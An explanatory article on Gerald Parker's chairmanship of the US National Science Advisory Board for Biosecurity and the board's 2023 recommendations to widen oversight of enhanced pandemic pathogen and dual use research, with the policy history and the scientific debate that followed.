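# Gerald Parker, the US biosecurity advisory board and its 2023 recommendations on enhanced pandemic pathogen research

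## Gerald Parker, the advisory board and the rules before 2022

Gerald W. Parker Jr. is an American veterinarian, scientist and former Army officer who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) until the end of 2024. The NSABB is a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on life sciences research that could do serious harm through misuse or accident. Under Parker, the board reviewed the federal rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and on 27 January 2023 it unanimously approved recommendations for wider and stricter oversight. The final report came out that March.

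Most public argument about this work uses the term "gain-of-function research", which is too broad. It covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and only a small part of that relates to pandemics. The federal rules for that part developed piecemeal, usually after something had gone wrong or alarmed people, and the board's 2023 proposals are mostly meant to fix problems in those rules.

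### From an Army laboratory to the chair

Parker trained as a veterinarian at Texas A&M University and did graduate work in biomedical sciences at Baylor College of Medicine. He spent more than 26 years on active duty, mainly in military medical research, and commanded the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID). He then held senior civilian posts at the Department of Homeland Security, the health department (HHS) and the Department of Defense, according to his biography on the *Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center* page of Texas A&M's Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs. At HHS he was the second-ranking official for preparedness and response. At Defense he oversaw the $1.4 billion Chemical and Biological Defense Program (the figure is from the university's announcement of his hiring, Vital Record's *DoD senior executive to lead national public health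 preparedness initiatives*). He moved to Texas A&M in 2013.

Parker had run a laboratory that held dangerous pathogens before he took up the subject, and he has never argued for closing such laboratories. In *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* (Parker, 2023), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he called high-containment laboratories the foundation of the response to new diseases. He testified in his own name, not the board's.

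Official records date the end of Parker's time as chair more precisely than the start. The Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs gives his term as 2019 to 2024. The board held no meetings between May 2017 and January 2020, so a 2019 appointment would not appear in its minutes from that year. The agenda of the NSABB (2020) for 23 and 24 January 2020 shows Parker welcoming the members, leading the discussion and adjourning the meeting, but gives him no title. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022), for 28 February 2022, and the agenda of the NSABB (2024), for 21 November 2024, both list him as chair. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025) announced his successor on 7 January 2025. Levinson was a science policy official who had sat on the board during the review. Parker went on to a White House post, which CBS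 News described as head of the pandemic office.

### A board that can only advise

The board's April 2024 charter, posted on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, allows up to 25 voting members. The HHS secretary appoints them and picks the chair. They serve as individual experts for terms of up to four years, and their fields range from virology and plant health to law enforcement and ethics. Officials from HHS, Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the intelligence director's office sit with them but have no vote. The board advises the HHS secretary, the NIH director and other interested departments. The charter puts its running costs at $147,127 a year, plus about a fifth of one employee's time. NIH, which funds most of the research in question,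 supplies the staff.

The charter does not let the board approve or stop experiments or write rules. In May 2016 Gerald Epstein, who was then coordinating policy on the subject at OSTP, told members that their recommendations were advisory, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). He said some would easily become policy and others would not. The board, in turn, did not need to limit its recommendations to what officials could readily do.

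The board also does not check individual grants. When a member asked in February 2022 whether it would look at how particular projects had been approved, Parker answered that the board dealt with policy as a whole.

In 2007 the board proposed a framework for overseeing research that could be misused. According to Parker, the government did nothing with it until 2012, when two influenza papers forced it to act.

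### The first rules, 2004 to 2014

The idea behind that framework came from the Fink report, a 2004 study by the National Research Council. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that should receive extra review before anyone performs them, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, or change which species it can infect. The government set up the NSABB soon afterwards.

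For some years this worry was fairly abstract. Then in late 2011 officials asked the board to look at two unpublished papers on H5N1 avian influenza. The virus was devastating bird populations and had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Both papers described altered versions that could spread through the air between mammals. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the board, which had no authority over the journals, first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers with certain details removed, but reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously for one revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. According to the NSABB's 2016 summary, the board changed its recommendation because of legal and logistical barriers to redaction.

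Influenza researchers, including the papers' lead researchers, had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. The episode showed that the United States had no general policy on making pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

In March 2012 the government issued a policy on a wider category, dual use research of concern (DURC). *Charge to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* (Wolinetz, 2020) reproduces the definition then in use. It covers life sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply, with serious and broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. In practice, a project was assessed against that definition only if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to produce one of seven listed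 effects, such as greater transmissibility. If the project was DURC, the funding agency weighed its risks against its benefits and reviewed a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could also decline to fund the project.

A second DURC policy, issued in September 2014, required the universities and laboratories that received the funding to identify such research themselves and work with the funder to manage it. The policy took effect on 24 September 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023).

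The two policies would have covered the H5N1 experiments, because their list included highly pathogenic avian influenza, but it included no coronaviruses. Epstein also criticizes the policies for holding work that might start a pandemic to the same standard as work whose worst outcome was far milder. HHS had partly addressed that second problem in February 2013 with a framework for H5N1 alone, which required review by the department, above the agency funding the research. The later rules all copied this arrangement.

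In 2014, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild influenza culture with H5N1. None of these lapses involved enhancing a pathogen, but they made it harder to argue that the country's best laboratories could be relied on to avoid mistakes. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted the creation of potential pandemic pathogens curtailed until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the work was essential, that researchers could do it safely, and that the results of research are too unpredictable for such assessments to be accurate.

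On 17 October 2014 the White House sided for the time being with the first group by pausing federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Agency heads could exempt a project only if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

### The 2016 report and the P3CO framework

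The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, and the government asked the NSABB for advice on one. The board could draw on two National Academies symposia and a long risk and benefit analysis by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific. It finished its report on 24 May 2016, under Parker's predecessor, Samuel Stanley.

The 2016 report found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It defined that subset by what an experiment would produce, and no longer by a list of organisms, which can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. For research inside the subset, the board proposed a multidisciplinary review at department level before any decision to fund, guided by eight principles. Reviewers would have to find, for instance, that the pathogen could arise by natural processes, that no safer method would answer the same question equally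 well, and that the potential benefits justified the risks. The board considered banning particular kinds of study but chose not to list any, though it found that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It also wanted the government to look for ways to cover privately funded work.

Much of this became policy within a year. In *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), issued on 9 January, OSTP told agencies to set up reviews "generally aligned" with the board's approach. HHS adopted its own version that December. Both documents are known as P3CO, for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. Once the HHS version was in place, NIH ended its pause on 19 December with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The other departments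 never wrote P3CO policies, and the 2014 pause stayed in force for them.

Everything in P3CO depends on the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen (PPP). To count as one, a pathogen has to meet both of these conditions:

1. It must be "likely highly transmissible" and also "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people.
2. It must be "likely highly virulent" and also "likely to cause significant morbidity and/or mortality" among them.

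A pathogen had to meet both conditions, so a virus that spreads very quickly but kills only a small share of the people it infects could fall outside the rules. The board tried to close this gap in 2023.

An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is a PPP that results from raising a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Only the end product has to be a PPP, so the starting organism can be quite harmless to humans, though people often misread the term as meaning a PPP that somebody has made worse. Pathogens circulating in nature, or recovered from it, are never ePPPs, however dangerous they are.

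OSTP also excluded two categories of work from the definition: surveillance, including sampling and sequencing, and vaccine development and production. In 2016, the board had given both as examples of work that would generally not need review, but had added that any study generating a pathogen with the two properties would need it. Under the 2017 wording, a vaccine project that produced such a pathogen was exempt. Epstein, who had coordinated the policy process, says this contradicted the board's recommendation.

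A proposal first had to pass an expert review of its science. The funding agency then assessed whether the project could be "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an ePPP. Only if it could did the agency refer the proposal to HHS, where a multidisciplinary group considered its benefits, its safety and security risks, and the plans for reducing those risks. ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from the HHS preparedness office, describes the review as an aid to the agency's funding decision. After a favorable review, the agency could still reject the project or fund it with or without conditions. The OSTP guidance ruled out funding if the review was unfavorable.

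The weak point was that the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether anyone else would review it. The wording of the criteria applied later in the process was also a weakness. OSTP had written its eight principles as requirements that a project must satisfy, but HHS called them criteria to "consider", which seems to allow trading one against another. It is unknown whether this ever affected a decision.

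### Three referrals

Parker told the House subcommittee in October 2023 that funding agencies had referred only three projects for department review since 2017, citing a count from the previous year. He added that nobody knew how many they should have referred. He considered the policy adequate as strategy but poor in execution: it was six pages long and came with no worked examples, training materials, standard for weighing risk against benefit, or money to carry it out.

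According to Epstein, HHS approved two projects left over from the pause in 2018, after changes to lower their risks and raise their benefits. It funded only the parts of the third project, submitted in 2019, that involved no ePPPs. HHS rejected a fourth, which it received in 2024, after Parker's testimony.

A low count could mean that the category is tiny, as the board had intended. Epstein doubts that this fully explains it, and reports that the people who wrote the policy were surprised by the figure. He compares it with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, who asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate ePPPs. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several may have worked at the same place, and some had probably misunderstood the term, which is confusing, so the survey does not measure how many projects escaped review. But if dozens of biosafety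 professionals could not tell what the rule covered, a system that depended on people to spot the relevant proposals was unreliable.

### The charges of January 2020 and February 2022

The board's next assignment came after press reports in early 2019 disclosed that HHS had approved new ePPP experiments without telling the public. When the board met in Bethesda in January 2020, for the first time in more than two and a half years, NIH asked it to advise first on how to balance security against openness in discussing such research, and then to review the DURC and P3CO policies. According to Wolinetz's slides, the first report was due by early summer 2020 and the second in spring 2021.

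Neither appeared. Within weeks, many of the members were working mostly on COVID-19, and NIH suspended the assignment. The board did not meet again for two years. In that time, the dispute over the pandemic's origin turned an obscure funding rule into a national political issue.

The board reconvened online on 28 February 2022, with Parker chairing and all 16 members present. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's acting director, announced a wider charge and changed the order of work. In the first phase, the board would now review P3CO, including whether its scope was right, how it should apply to research that the United States supports abroad, and how much to disclose. In the second, it would review the DURC policies, including whether a fixed list of agents and experiments still made sense, and consider whether to merge the two systems.

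Members immediately raised differing objections to the existing rules. According to the NSABB's minutes, Mark Denison, an infectious disease specialist at Vanderbilt University, called P3CO inadequate because its exemptions covered vaccine and surveillance work but not antiviral drugs. He also warned against rules that would slow the response to an emergency. Kenneth Bernard, a former White House biodefense adviser, worried about giving other countries an advantage. Levinson recalled that some researchers had already moved their laboratories abroad, and feared that students would avoid fields that had become too hard to enter. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, was more concerned about a race to the bottom, in which places with weaker rules allow risks that the value of the research does not justify.

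NIH wanted the work finished by the end of 2022. Parker told the members they would have to start immediately, and backed a plan to divide them into two working groups, one for each phase.

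## The review of 2022 and the recommendations of 2023

The two working groups spent eleven months on the review. Parker and Syra Madad, who directed the special pathogens program of New York City's public hospitals, co-chaired the group on P3CO. Dennis Metzger, an emeritus professor of immunology at Albany Medical College, chaired the group on DURC. NIH held public sessions on 27 April and 29 June 2022 to hear how each set of rules worked in practice. The groups also consulted federal officials, researchers, university compliance staff, national security experts and journal publishers.

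The P3CO group's proposals came first, in NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* (2022), which NIH opened to public discussion on 21 September. The group wanted the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen to include fast-spreading pathogens of low or moderate virulence, and more virulent ones that spread less easily. It offered no exact wording, and it also asked the government to "reconsider" the exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. The joint draft of both groups followed in January. NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023) has 13 findings, each with a matching recommendation, and uses "must" in many places where the September text had "should".

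On 18 January 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a review of P3CO, *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), nine days before the board voted. GAO found that HHS had no documented standard for "reasonably anticipated", the phrase that determines whether a funding agency refers a proposal to the department. Two officials could read the same proposal and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rule, so HHS could not be sure that it was receiving every proposal it should review. All three referrals up to then had come from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

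That finding is also a problem for the board's own proposal, which uses the phrase twice. Under the new wording, a project would need department-level review if one could reasonably anticipate both that it would enhance a pathogen and that the result would meet the definition. The working groups asked for guidance and examples but did not define the phrase. That September, OSTP suggested in a Federal Register (2023) notice that it should mean a relevant expert would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely would not count.

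### A definition that COVID-19 would meet

The working groups considered the 2017 definition too narrow because it covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The coronavirus had killed only a small fraction of the people it infected but had still caused a global catastrophe.

The board kept the 2017 tests of spread and harm but lowered "highly" to "moderately or highly" in each. It also joined the tests with "and/or", where the old definition had "and", and added a condition: the pathogen must be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, to the capacity of public health systems to function, or to national security. As logical conditions, the definitions are:

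- 2017: high spread AND high harm
- 2023: (moderate or high spread OR moderate or high harm) AND severe threat

The OR is inclusive, so a pathogen that passes both tests also qualifies. The review would still cover only enhanced pathogens, so the three hypothetical ones below all come from laboratory work.

| Hypothetical pathogen | 2017 definition | 2023 tests of spread and harm | 2023 definition in full |
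|---|---|---|---|
| Very transmissible, moderately virulent | Not covered: fails on harm | Passes both | Covered, if reviewers find a severe threat, which is likely |
| Very virulent, barely transmissible | Not covered: fails on spread | Passes on harm alone | Uncertain: depends on the severe-threat condition |
| Very transmissible, mild | Not covered: fails on harm | Passes on spread alone | Usually not covered, unless mass illness would overwhelm health services |

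The very transmissible, moderately virulent pathogen resembles the virus that causes COVID-19, and Parker told Congress that the wider criteria describe viruses of that kind. It qualifies because the criteria include the word "moderately", and it would qualify even if the board had kept a plain "and" between the tests.

The other two pathogens each have only one of the two traits, so a plain "and" would exclude both immediately. With "and/or", the outcome depends on the severe-threat condition. An infection that kills most of its victims but rarely spreads from person to person would normally die out, so it is hard to call it a severe threat to public health, though reviewers might still see a threat to national security if somebody could spread it deliberately. A virus that gives nearly everyone a runny nose is easily transmissible enough to qualify, so only the severe-threat condition keeps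 it out of department-level review.

So for pathogens with a single dangerous trait, the decision depends almost entirely on a condition that has no threshold. This lets reviewers use their judgment about organisms nobody has seen yet, but gives a researcher writing a proposal little certainty. "Moderately" is also vague. In its September notice, OSTP asked the public which characteristics would clarify what "moderately virulent" and "moderately transmissible" meant.

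### Exemptions, duties and disclosure

The 2017 policy exempted surveillance and vaccine work. The working groups argued that reviewers should consider what a project might produce, not its purpose. They also thought the exemptions unnecessary because the review already weighs benefits, including whether the research is critical to public health. The summary of the January draft recommends that the government remove the "blanket exclusions", while the fuller text still recommends only reconsidering them, though it adds that they "are not needed". OSTP read the final report as recommending removal.

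Even without the exemption, most surveillance would fall outside the definition and not need federal review, because collecting and sequencing a natural virus does not enhance it. The board wanted an urgent department-level review for projects that met the definition and could not wait. In September, the P3CO group had made this fast track depend on a declared public health emergency or an instruction from the HHS secretary. The January draft left the decision to "the appropriate authority" and set no time limit for the review.

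P3CO had also given scientists and their institutions almost no duties. An appendix to the draft lists their responsibilities under P3CO as "No requirements explicitly articulated", though they supplied documents if federal reviewers asked for them. The board wanted investigators and institutions to help identify ePPP research before it began, and to tell the institution and the funder if unexpected results later changed the assessment. It wanted the government to provide money, technical help and a designated office to advise them. The government would also write the instructions that P3CO had lacked, with examples of modifications that would and would not bring research under the policy.

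One of the less noticed proposals concerned the standard for approving a project. Under the HHS criteria, reviewers considered whether any "equally efficacious" and safer method could address "the same question". The board wanted them to find that no feasible, scientifically sound alternative could obtain the same benefits at less risk, and that the researchers had eliminated all unnecessary risks. The board took this approach from the Belmont Report, the statement of ethical principles behind US rules on human research subjects. The change could matter a good deal because scientists can often frame a question so narrowly that only the risky experiment will answer it, but would find it harder to show that only that experiment could lead to, say, a better vaccine.

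The board asked for only a limited increase in transparency. It found that the HHS review group had suitable expertise, and that confidentiality protected sensitive information and let the reviewers speak freely. HHS already published the outcomes of its reviews, and the board wanted it to also publish a summary of the main reasons for each funding decision. In September, the P3CO group had only asked the government to consider doing so.

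### DURC review without a list

Metzger's group was less critical of the policies it examined. Universities and agencies had found the DURC rules manageable, partly because the government had issued a guide and allowed a year to prepare. But the rules were too narrow, applying to only 15 agents and toxins when the separate federal program that regulates the possession of dangerous agents listed 68, by Parker's count.

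The group proposed to drop the list and keep the seven experimental effects. These are:

- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- conferring resistance to treatment, or helping the agent evade detection
- increasing its stability or transmissibility, or making it easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
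- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research on any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or other agent would need assessment if one could reasonably anticipate any of these effects. The group also wanted to delete "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC, since those words limited it to deliberate misuse and left out accidents.

Some institutions already reviewed all their pathogen research in this way. For others, the number of projects to assess "could significantly increase", according to the NSABB draft, which gives no estimate. To limit the burden, investigators and institutions would do most of the sorting and flag the projects for federal agencies to concentrate on.

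The board did not recommend DURC review "at this time" for in silico research, meaning work done by computation alone, such as modeling, or for research that uses only genes from pathogens. It reasoned that computed results usually need laboratory work to confirm them, and that this work would often come under the new rules. That reasoning addresses the risk of accidents better than the risk of misuse. A computer model cannot infect anyone, but it can produce dangerous information before any laboratory work begins, and the DURC policies exist largely to control such information. The working groups acknowledged that in silico methods could yield knowledge open to misuse, and asked the government to keep the question under review.

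They also wanted journals to adopt more uniform policies for spotting risky manuscripts, and the government to consider similar oversight for enhanced pathogens that threaten animals or crops.

### Research without federal money

P3CO applied only to federally funded research. The DURC rules also covered privately funded projects at any institution that took federal money for life sciences. Neither covered a company with no federal funding, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

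In *The New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) gave a recent example of the gap. Boston University had been criticized for an experiment with the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. The university said no federal panel had vetted the experiment partly because the federal government had not funded it, although federal money had helped develop the tools it used.

The board wanted equivalent oversight regardless of funding source, but its draft was inconsistent about which research this would cover. The summary's recommendation covers all relevant research conducted in the United States, while the fuller text covers only research at institutions that federal agencies support, which would exclude companies without federal support. Any ePPP research abroad with US support, including support passed on through a subcontract, would face review equivalent to that for domestic research.

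NIH and OSTP cannot impose grant conditions on companies that take no grants. Board members told reporters that extending oversight to privately funded research would probably require legislation, and Parker said, "This will be a hard one to solve." The Congressional Research Service later noted that it was difficult to know how much privately funded research such a rule would cover.

### One proposal through the new system

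DURC and P3CO reviews overlapped, but they started at different times and different people were responsible for them. The board recommended a single framework, with closer scrutiny for riskier research.

Suppose a university virologist plans to study an animal virus that does not infect people and is not among the 15 DURC agents. She thinks the work might enable the virus to infect people and spread among them. Under the old rules, nobody would have to ask whether the project could create an ePPP until her application reached the funding agency.

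Under the board's plan, she would have to notify her institution before starting, because her project involves a pathogen and might produce at least one of the seven effects. A local committee would check her assessment, consider whether the result might be an ePPP, and work with her on reducing the risks. If it was unsure, it would consult the new federal office. Her grant application would then state which effects she anticipated and confirm that the institution had reviewed the work.

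The funding agency would do its usual scientific review and independently assess what the university had flagged. If the project was DURC but could not reasonably be expected to yield an ePPP, the agency and the university would agree on a plan to manage the risks. If the project could reasonably be expected to yield one, the agency would refer it to the department for the same kind of review as under P3CO, but with the stricter test for safer alternatives. The agency would still make the funding decision, and the government would publish the main reasons. If the virus later behaved in a way the researcher had not predicted, she would have to report it and the assessment would start again.

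The draft adds earlier checks, but the investigators and institutions making them also want the grant. A researcher knows her own experiment best, but she also has the most to lose from a delay. To make sure that investigators and institutions did their part, the draft suggested training, shared good practice and revised application forms, but not audits or penalties.

### The meeting of 27 January 2023

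Twelve of the board's 13 members met online to consider the draft. They did not object to merging the two systems, but they disagreed about how broad the new one should be and who should run it.

Denison was the most worried about breadth. He accepted that the DURC list omitted dangerous pathogens, but thought the replacement might be too broad. According to the minutes of the NSABB (2023), he said the draft conflated gain-of-function research with animal-to-human disease risk, surveillance and vaccine discovery. It also had no way to quickly exclude work that did not need oversight. The board's urgent review did not solve this problem, because such work would still have to be reviewed.

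Metzger and Levinson thought starting with the investigator would keep the process manageable. Parker agreed and argued for combining "bottom-up" review by scientists and institutions with "top-down" review by the government. He said that researchers and their institutions best understood the risks and benefits of their work, and that local oversight could resemble the committees that already review research on animals and human subjects. Federal guidance would make local decisions more consistent, and the department would still review possible ePPPs. He added that every level would need resources.

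London had reservations about how much of the work should go to institutions. An escaped pathogen would spread beyond the town whose university had approved the experiment, so people with no say in the decision would share the risk. He thought federal review would also reassure the public about research done in its name. Parker's arrangement meets this objection only when the institution or the funding agency identifies the project, because otherwise the department never sees it.

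Bernard wanted better oversight that was not more intrusive, and he wanted a period in which the government could change the policy if it did not work. He also considered federal funding for the local committees mandatory. Nobody proposed sending the draft back, and the members voted unanimously to accept it with modifications. Lyric Jorgenson, NIH's acting head of science policy, described the modifications as clarifications that would not alter the draft's intent. Zimmer and Mueller reported that Denison voted in favor despite his concern that the rules could constrain the testing of antibody treatments.

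London suggested the main structural change, which was to combine recommendation 7, on research abroad, with recommendation 12, on funding sources. He wanted the combined text to cover all domestic research, whoever paid for it. The merger reduced the 13 draft recommendations to 12. Members also asked for the road map of the whole review process to come before the other recommendations, and the integrated framework, last in the draft, became recommendation 1. The wider definition moved to number 2 with its wording unchanged. NIH posted the final report on 6 March 2023 and sent it to the HHS secretary, according to NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023).

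## The dispute over how much research to cover

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which has 36,000 members, welcomed the draft a week before the board voted on it. It noted that the board had adopted its suggestions and urged "swift implementation" (ASM, 2023). Many of the scientists who would have to work under the new rules were less happy. That February, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) answered the recommendations one by one in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, and warned that unnecessary review would slow most American microbiology. Three of the seven authors were editors-in-chief of ASM journals. ASM was more cautious by October, when it answered OSTP's request for comments. It warned that "overly rigid standards" would slow the response to new threats, and asked the government to consider the effects on research institutions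 and biotechnology companies.

Lowen and her co-authors accepted much of the draft. They agreed that the same oversight should apply whoever pays for the research, that US-supported work abroad should face equivalent review, and that one policy should replace two. They did not object in principle to uniform oversight of all pathogens, but they worried about how anyone would decide which experiments needed review.

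### The argument about COVID-19's origin

The dispute over scope became tied to the dispute over the pandemic's origin. The day before the vote, more than 150 virologists published a commentary, *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues). According to OPB's *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments* (2023), they held that all the evidence so far pointed to a natural origin. They feared that speculation about a Chinese laboratory was driving calls for rules that would stifle basic research. A year later, Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues wrote in *Virology—the path forward* (2024) that there was no credible evidence for a laboratory accident.

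People who wanted tighter rules had a different complaint about Wuhan. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* describes an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded through an NIH subgrant, that enhanced a SARS-like virus without the proper oversight. NIH explained that the result was unexpected. When NIH later asked for the complete laboratory notes, the institute refused. The case shows that a rule based on expected results can miss an experiment with unexpected ones, though it doesn't settle how the pandemic began.

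### Can anyone predict the outcome?

Seema Lakdawala, an influenza researcher at Emory University, told the board that it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among people. Gigi Gronvall, a senior scientist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the proposed standard assumed an unrealistic amount of knowledge. The center's director, Tom Inglesby, spoke in favor of the draft at the same meeting, according to the NSABB minutes.

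Lowen and colleagues explain that even for the best-studied pathogens, scientists only partly understand what makes them transmissible or virulent. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory models, which are imperfect guides to natural hosts and to the course of an epidemic. Virulence is also meaningful only in comparison with another strain. A committee of experts could therefore have full information about an experiment and still be unable to say whether the resulting pathogen would meet the definition.

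Rasmussen and colleagues give two examples. In 2001 researchers were surprised when an altered mousepox virus evaded a vaccine, but other scientists later suggested that the result was predictable. Some researchers also believed that H5N1 influenza could never become transmissible between mammals, but it has since done so both in the laboratory and in nature. Rasmussen and colleagues propose basing policy on observed results. Investigators would report any finding that might raise the risk to people, and other scientists would review it, without blame or an automatic halt to the work.

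Reports of that kind would deal with surprises better than forecasts can, and the board wanted them too. But they are a weak substitute for review in advance, because the pathogen already exists by the time anyone reports it. The H5N1 example also does little to support the critics' case, because the experts' mistake was to underestimate the danger.

The vague phrase "reasonably anticipated" had been in the rules since 2017, but the board's plan would make many more people apply it. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist and one of the board's original members, called the phrase "incredibly subjective" and expected institutions to interpret it inconsistently. His letter is in NSABB's *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity* (2023).

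### Routine experiments

Christopher Brooke, who studies seasonal influenza at the University of Illinois, told the board how harmless work could fall under the rules. Two of the seven effects that trigger DURC review are making an agent more harmful and changing which hosts or tissues it infects. The wording does not specify who is harmed or which hosts count. A human virus adapted to mice is more harmful to mice but generally less harmful to people. Brooke argued that the host-range category, read literally, covers most of modern virology, including the work behind older live vaccines. John Purdy, another virologist, pointed to a similar problem with resistance to treatment, since drug developers have to find out how easily a pathogen becomes resistant to a new drug.

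The old rules had the same loose wording but applied it to only 15 agents. Extending it to all pathogens would cover seasonal influenza, herpesviruses and other viruses that circulate all the time. Rasmussen and colleagues expected most of the extra burden to fall on research with these common viruses, because work with more dangerous agents already gets close scrutiny.

Critics sometimes confused the wider DURC assessment with department-level review. Anice Lowen, an Emory virologist, wrote to the board that the draft would require federal review of research on all pathogens, but the draft did not propose that. For example, a virus made more dangerous only to mice would not meet the severe-threat condition for department-level review. The project would need an assessment by the researcher and her university, and possibly a check by the funding agency.

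Rasmussen and her co-authors concede that a new system would probably classify such work as low risk, but they think slow, overloaded committees would still delay it and some scientists would give up. They cite the original SARS virus, which many institutions stopped studying after the government put it under the stricter select agent rules. They argue that this left the country less prepared for COVID-19. *Going Places*, a reply from Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter controls, points out that field studies before the pandemic had not found any bat coronavirus close to the one that caused it. It adds that the board's proposals would affect field studies much less than laboratories. This answers only part of the argument, which was largely about laboratories.

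The commentary also reports that scientists had stopped proposing work likely to need P3CO review and that NIH had rejected projects that had already passed it, but it gives no numbers. Funding agencies had referred only three projects for review by late 2023, so few can have passed and then been rejected. Scientists could have abandoned many more ideas, but nobody counts proposals that were never written. Researchers interviewed for Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) said that changing policies had delayed or discouraged lower-risk influenza and coronavirus studies even before the pandemic.

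Lowen and colleagues also objected to the board's borrowing from the Belmont Report. They argued that eliminating all risks is often impossible, but the draft asked researchers to eliminate only the unnecessary ones. More persuasively, they warned that the committees overseeing human research have become a bureaucracy in need of reform, and that the board risked copying it.

### Surveillance and vaccines

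The proposal to end the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work alarmed the virologists most. Lakdawala said that H5N1 had already overstretched surveillance systems, and that more review would make it harder to understand the risk to people. Lowen and her co-authors argued that surveillance done after the event is of little use, and that even a fast review takes time. They also worried about the yearly updates to influenza vaccines. Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University's medical campus in Shreveport, wanted the board to drop the proposal or name the activities that concerned it.

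The offer of a fast review for urgent projects did not reassure Richard Webby, an influenza researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital. He could not imagine that the board meant to treat collecting field samples as dangerous research. Experiments that clearly needed review did not worry him, but he feared that a university committee unsure whether the rule covered other work might stop it. A published list of surveillance activities that fall outside the rules would meet most of this objection without restoring the exclusion.

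Vaccine development is a harder case. Rasmussen and colleagues doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine could have arrived within a year without the exclusion, because developers needed versions of the virus that would infect small animals for testing. The unaltered virus already met the board's wider definition, so even a change intended only for mice could plausibly have required review. The length of any delay would have depended on the speed of the urgent review.

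### Supporters who wanted more

In the Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document "Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science"* (2023), Inglesby, Anita Cicero, Jaspreet Pannu, Marc Lipsitch and David Relman praised the board for making review depend on the pathogen likely to result, whatever approach the researchers took. This was the change that the virologists liked least. The five cited experiments on mpox and on the virus that causes COVID-19 that some experts regarded as ePPP research but that had not gone to the department for review. They took this as proof that the existing rules were inadequate.

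They doubted that the draft would fix this, because it did not specify who would decide which proposals went to the department, or when. They also objected to the new condition that a pathogen must pose a severe threat. They wrote that, in practice, a program manager at the funding agency would have to judge the severity at the start, but that the department's reviewers should make that judgment at the end. Rasmussen and her co-authors disliked the same condition because they thought nobody could predict such a threat.

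The letter had several other requests:

- Officials whose agency funds or takes part in a project should not help decide whether to approve it.
- Reviewers should distinguish practical benefits from unsupported claims.
- The public should see the assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before the research begins.
- The rules should cover genetic sequence information about enhanced pathogens and computational methods for designing them.

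On the last point the virologists sided with the board, which had left in silico research out for the time being.

Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, and five co-authors had written to the board in December 2022, before the January draft. They argued that US research ethics rules protect study participants, whereas ePPP research has hardly any participants and could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk. They wanted legally binding rules that also covered privately and foreign-funded work in the United States. They also wanted a moratorium until those rules were in place, perhaps with an exception for low-risk research on the COVID-19 virus.

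Eyal's group also objected to letting scientists decide whether their own work needs review, which they wrote "lets potential foxes guard the henhouse". They wanted reviewers from outside the research team, including members of the public. The January draft instead gave investigators and universities the first decision. Lowen and her co-authors wanted to go further and have local biosafety committees do most of the work. But Imperiale, who signed their editorial, had told the board a month earlier that many institutions probably lacked the expertise and that some central body would be necessary, even though it would slow things down.

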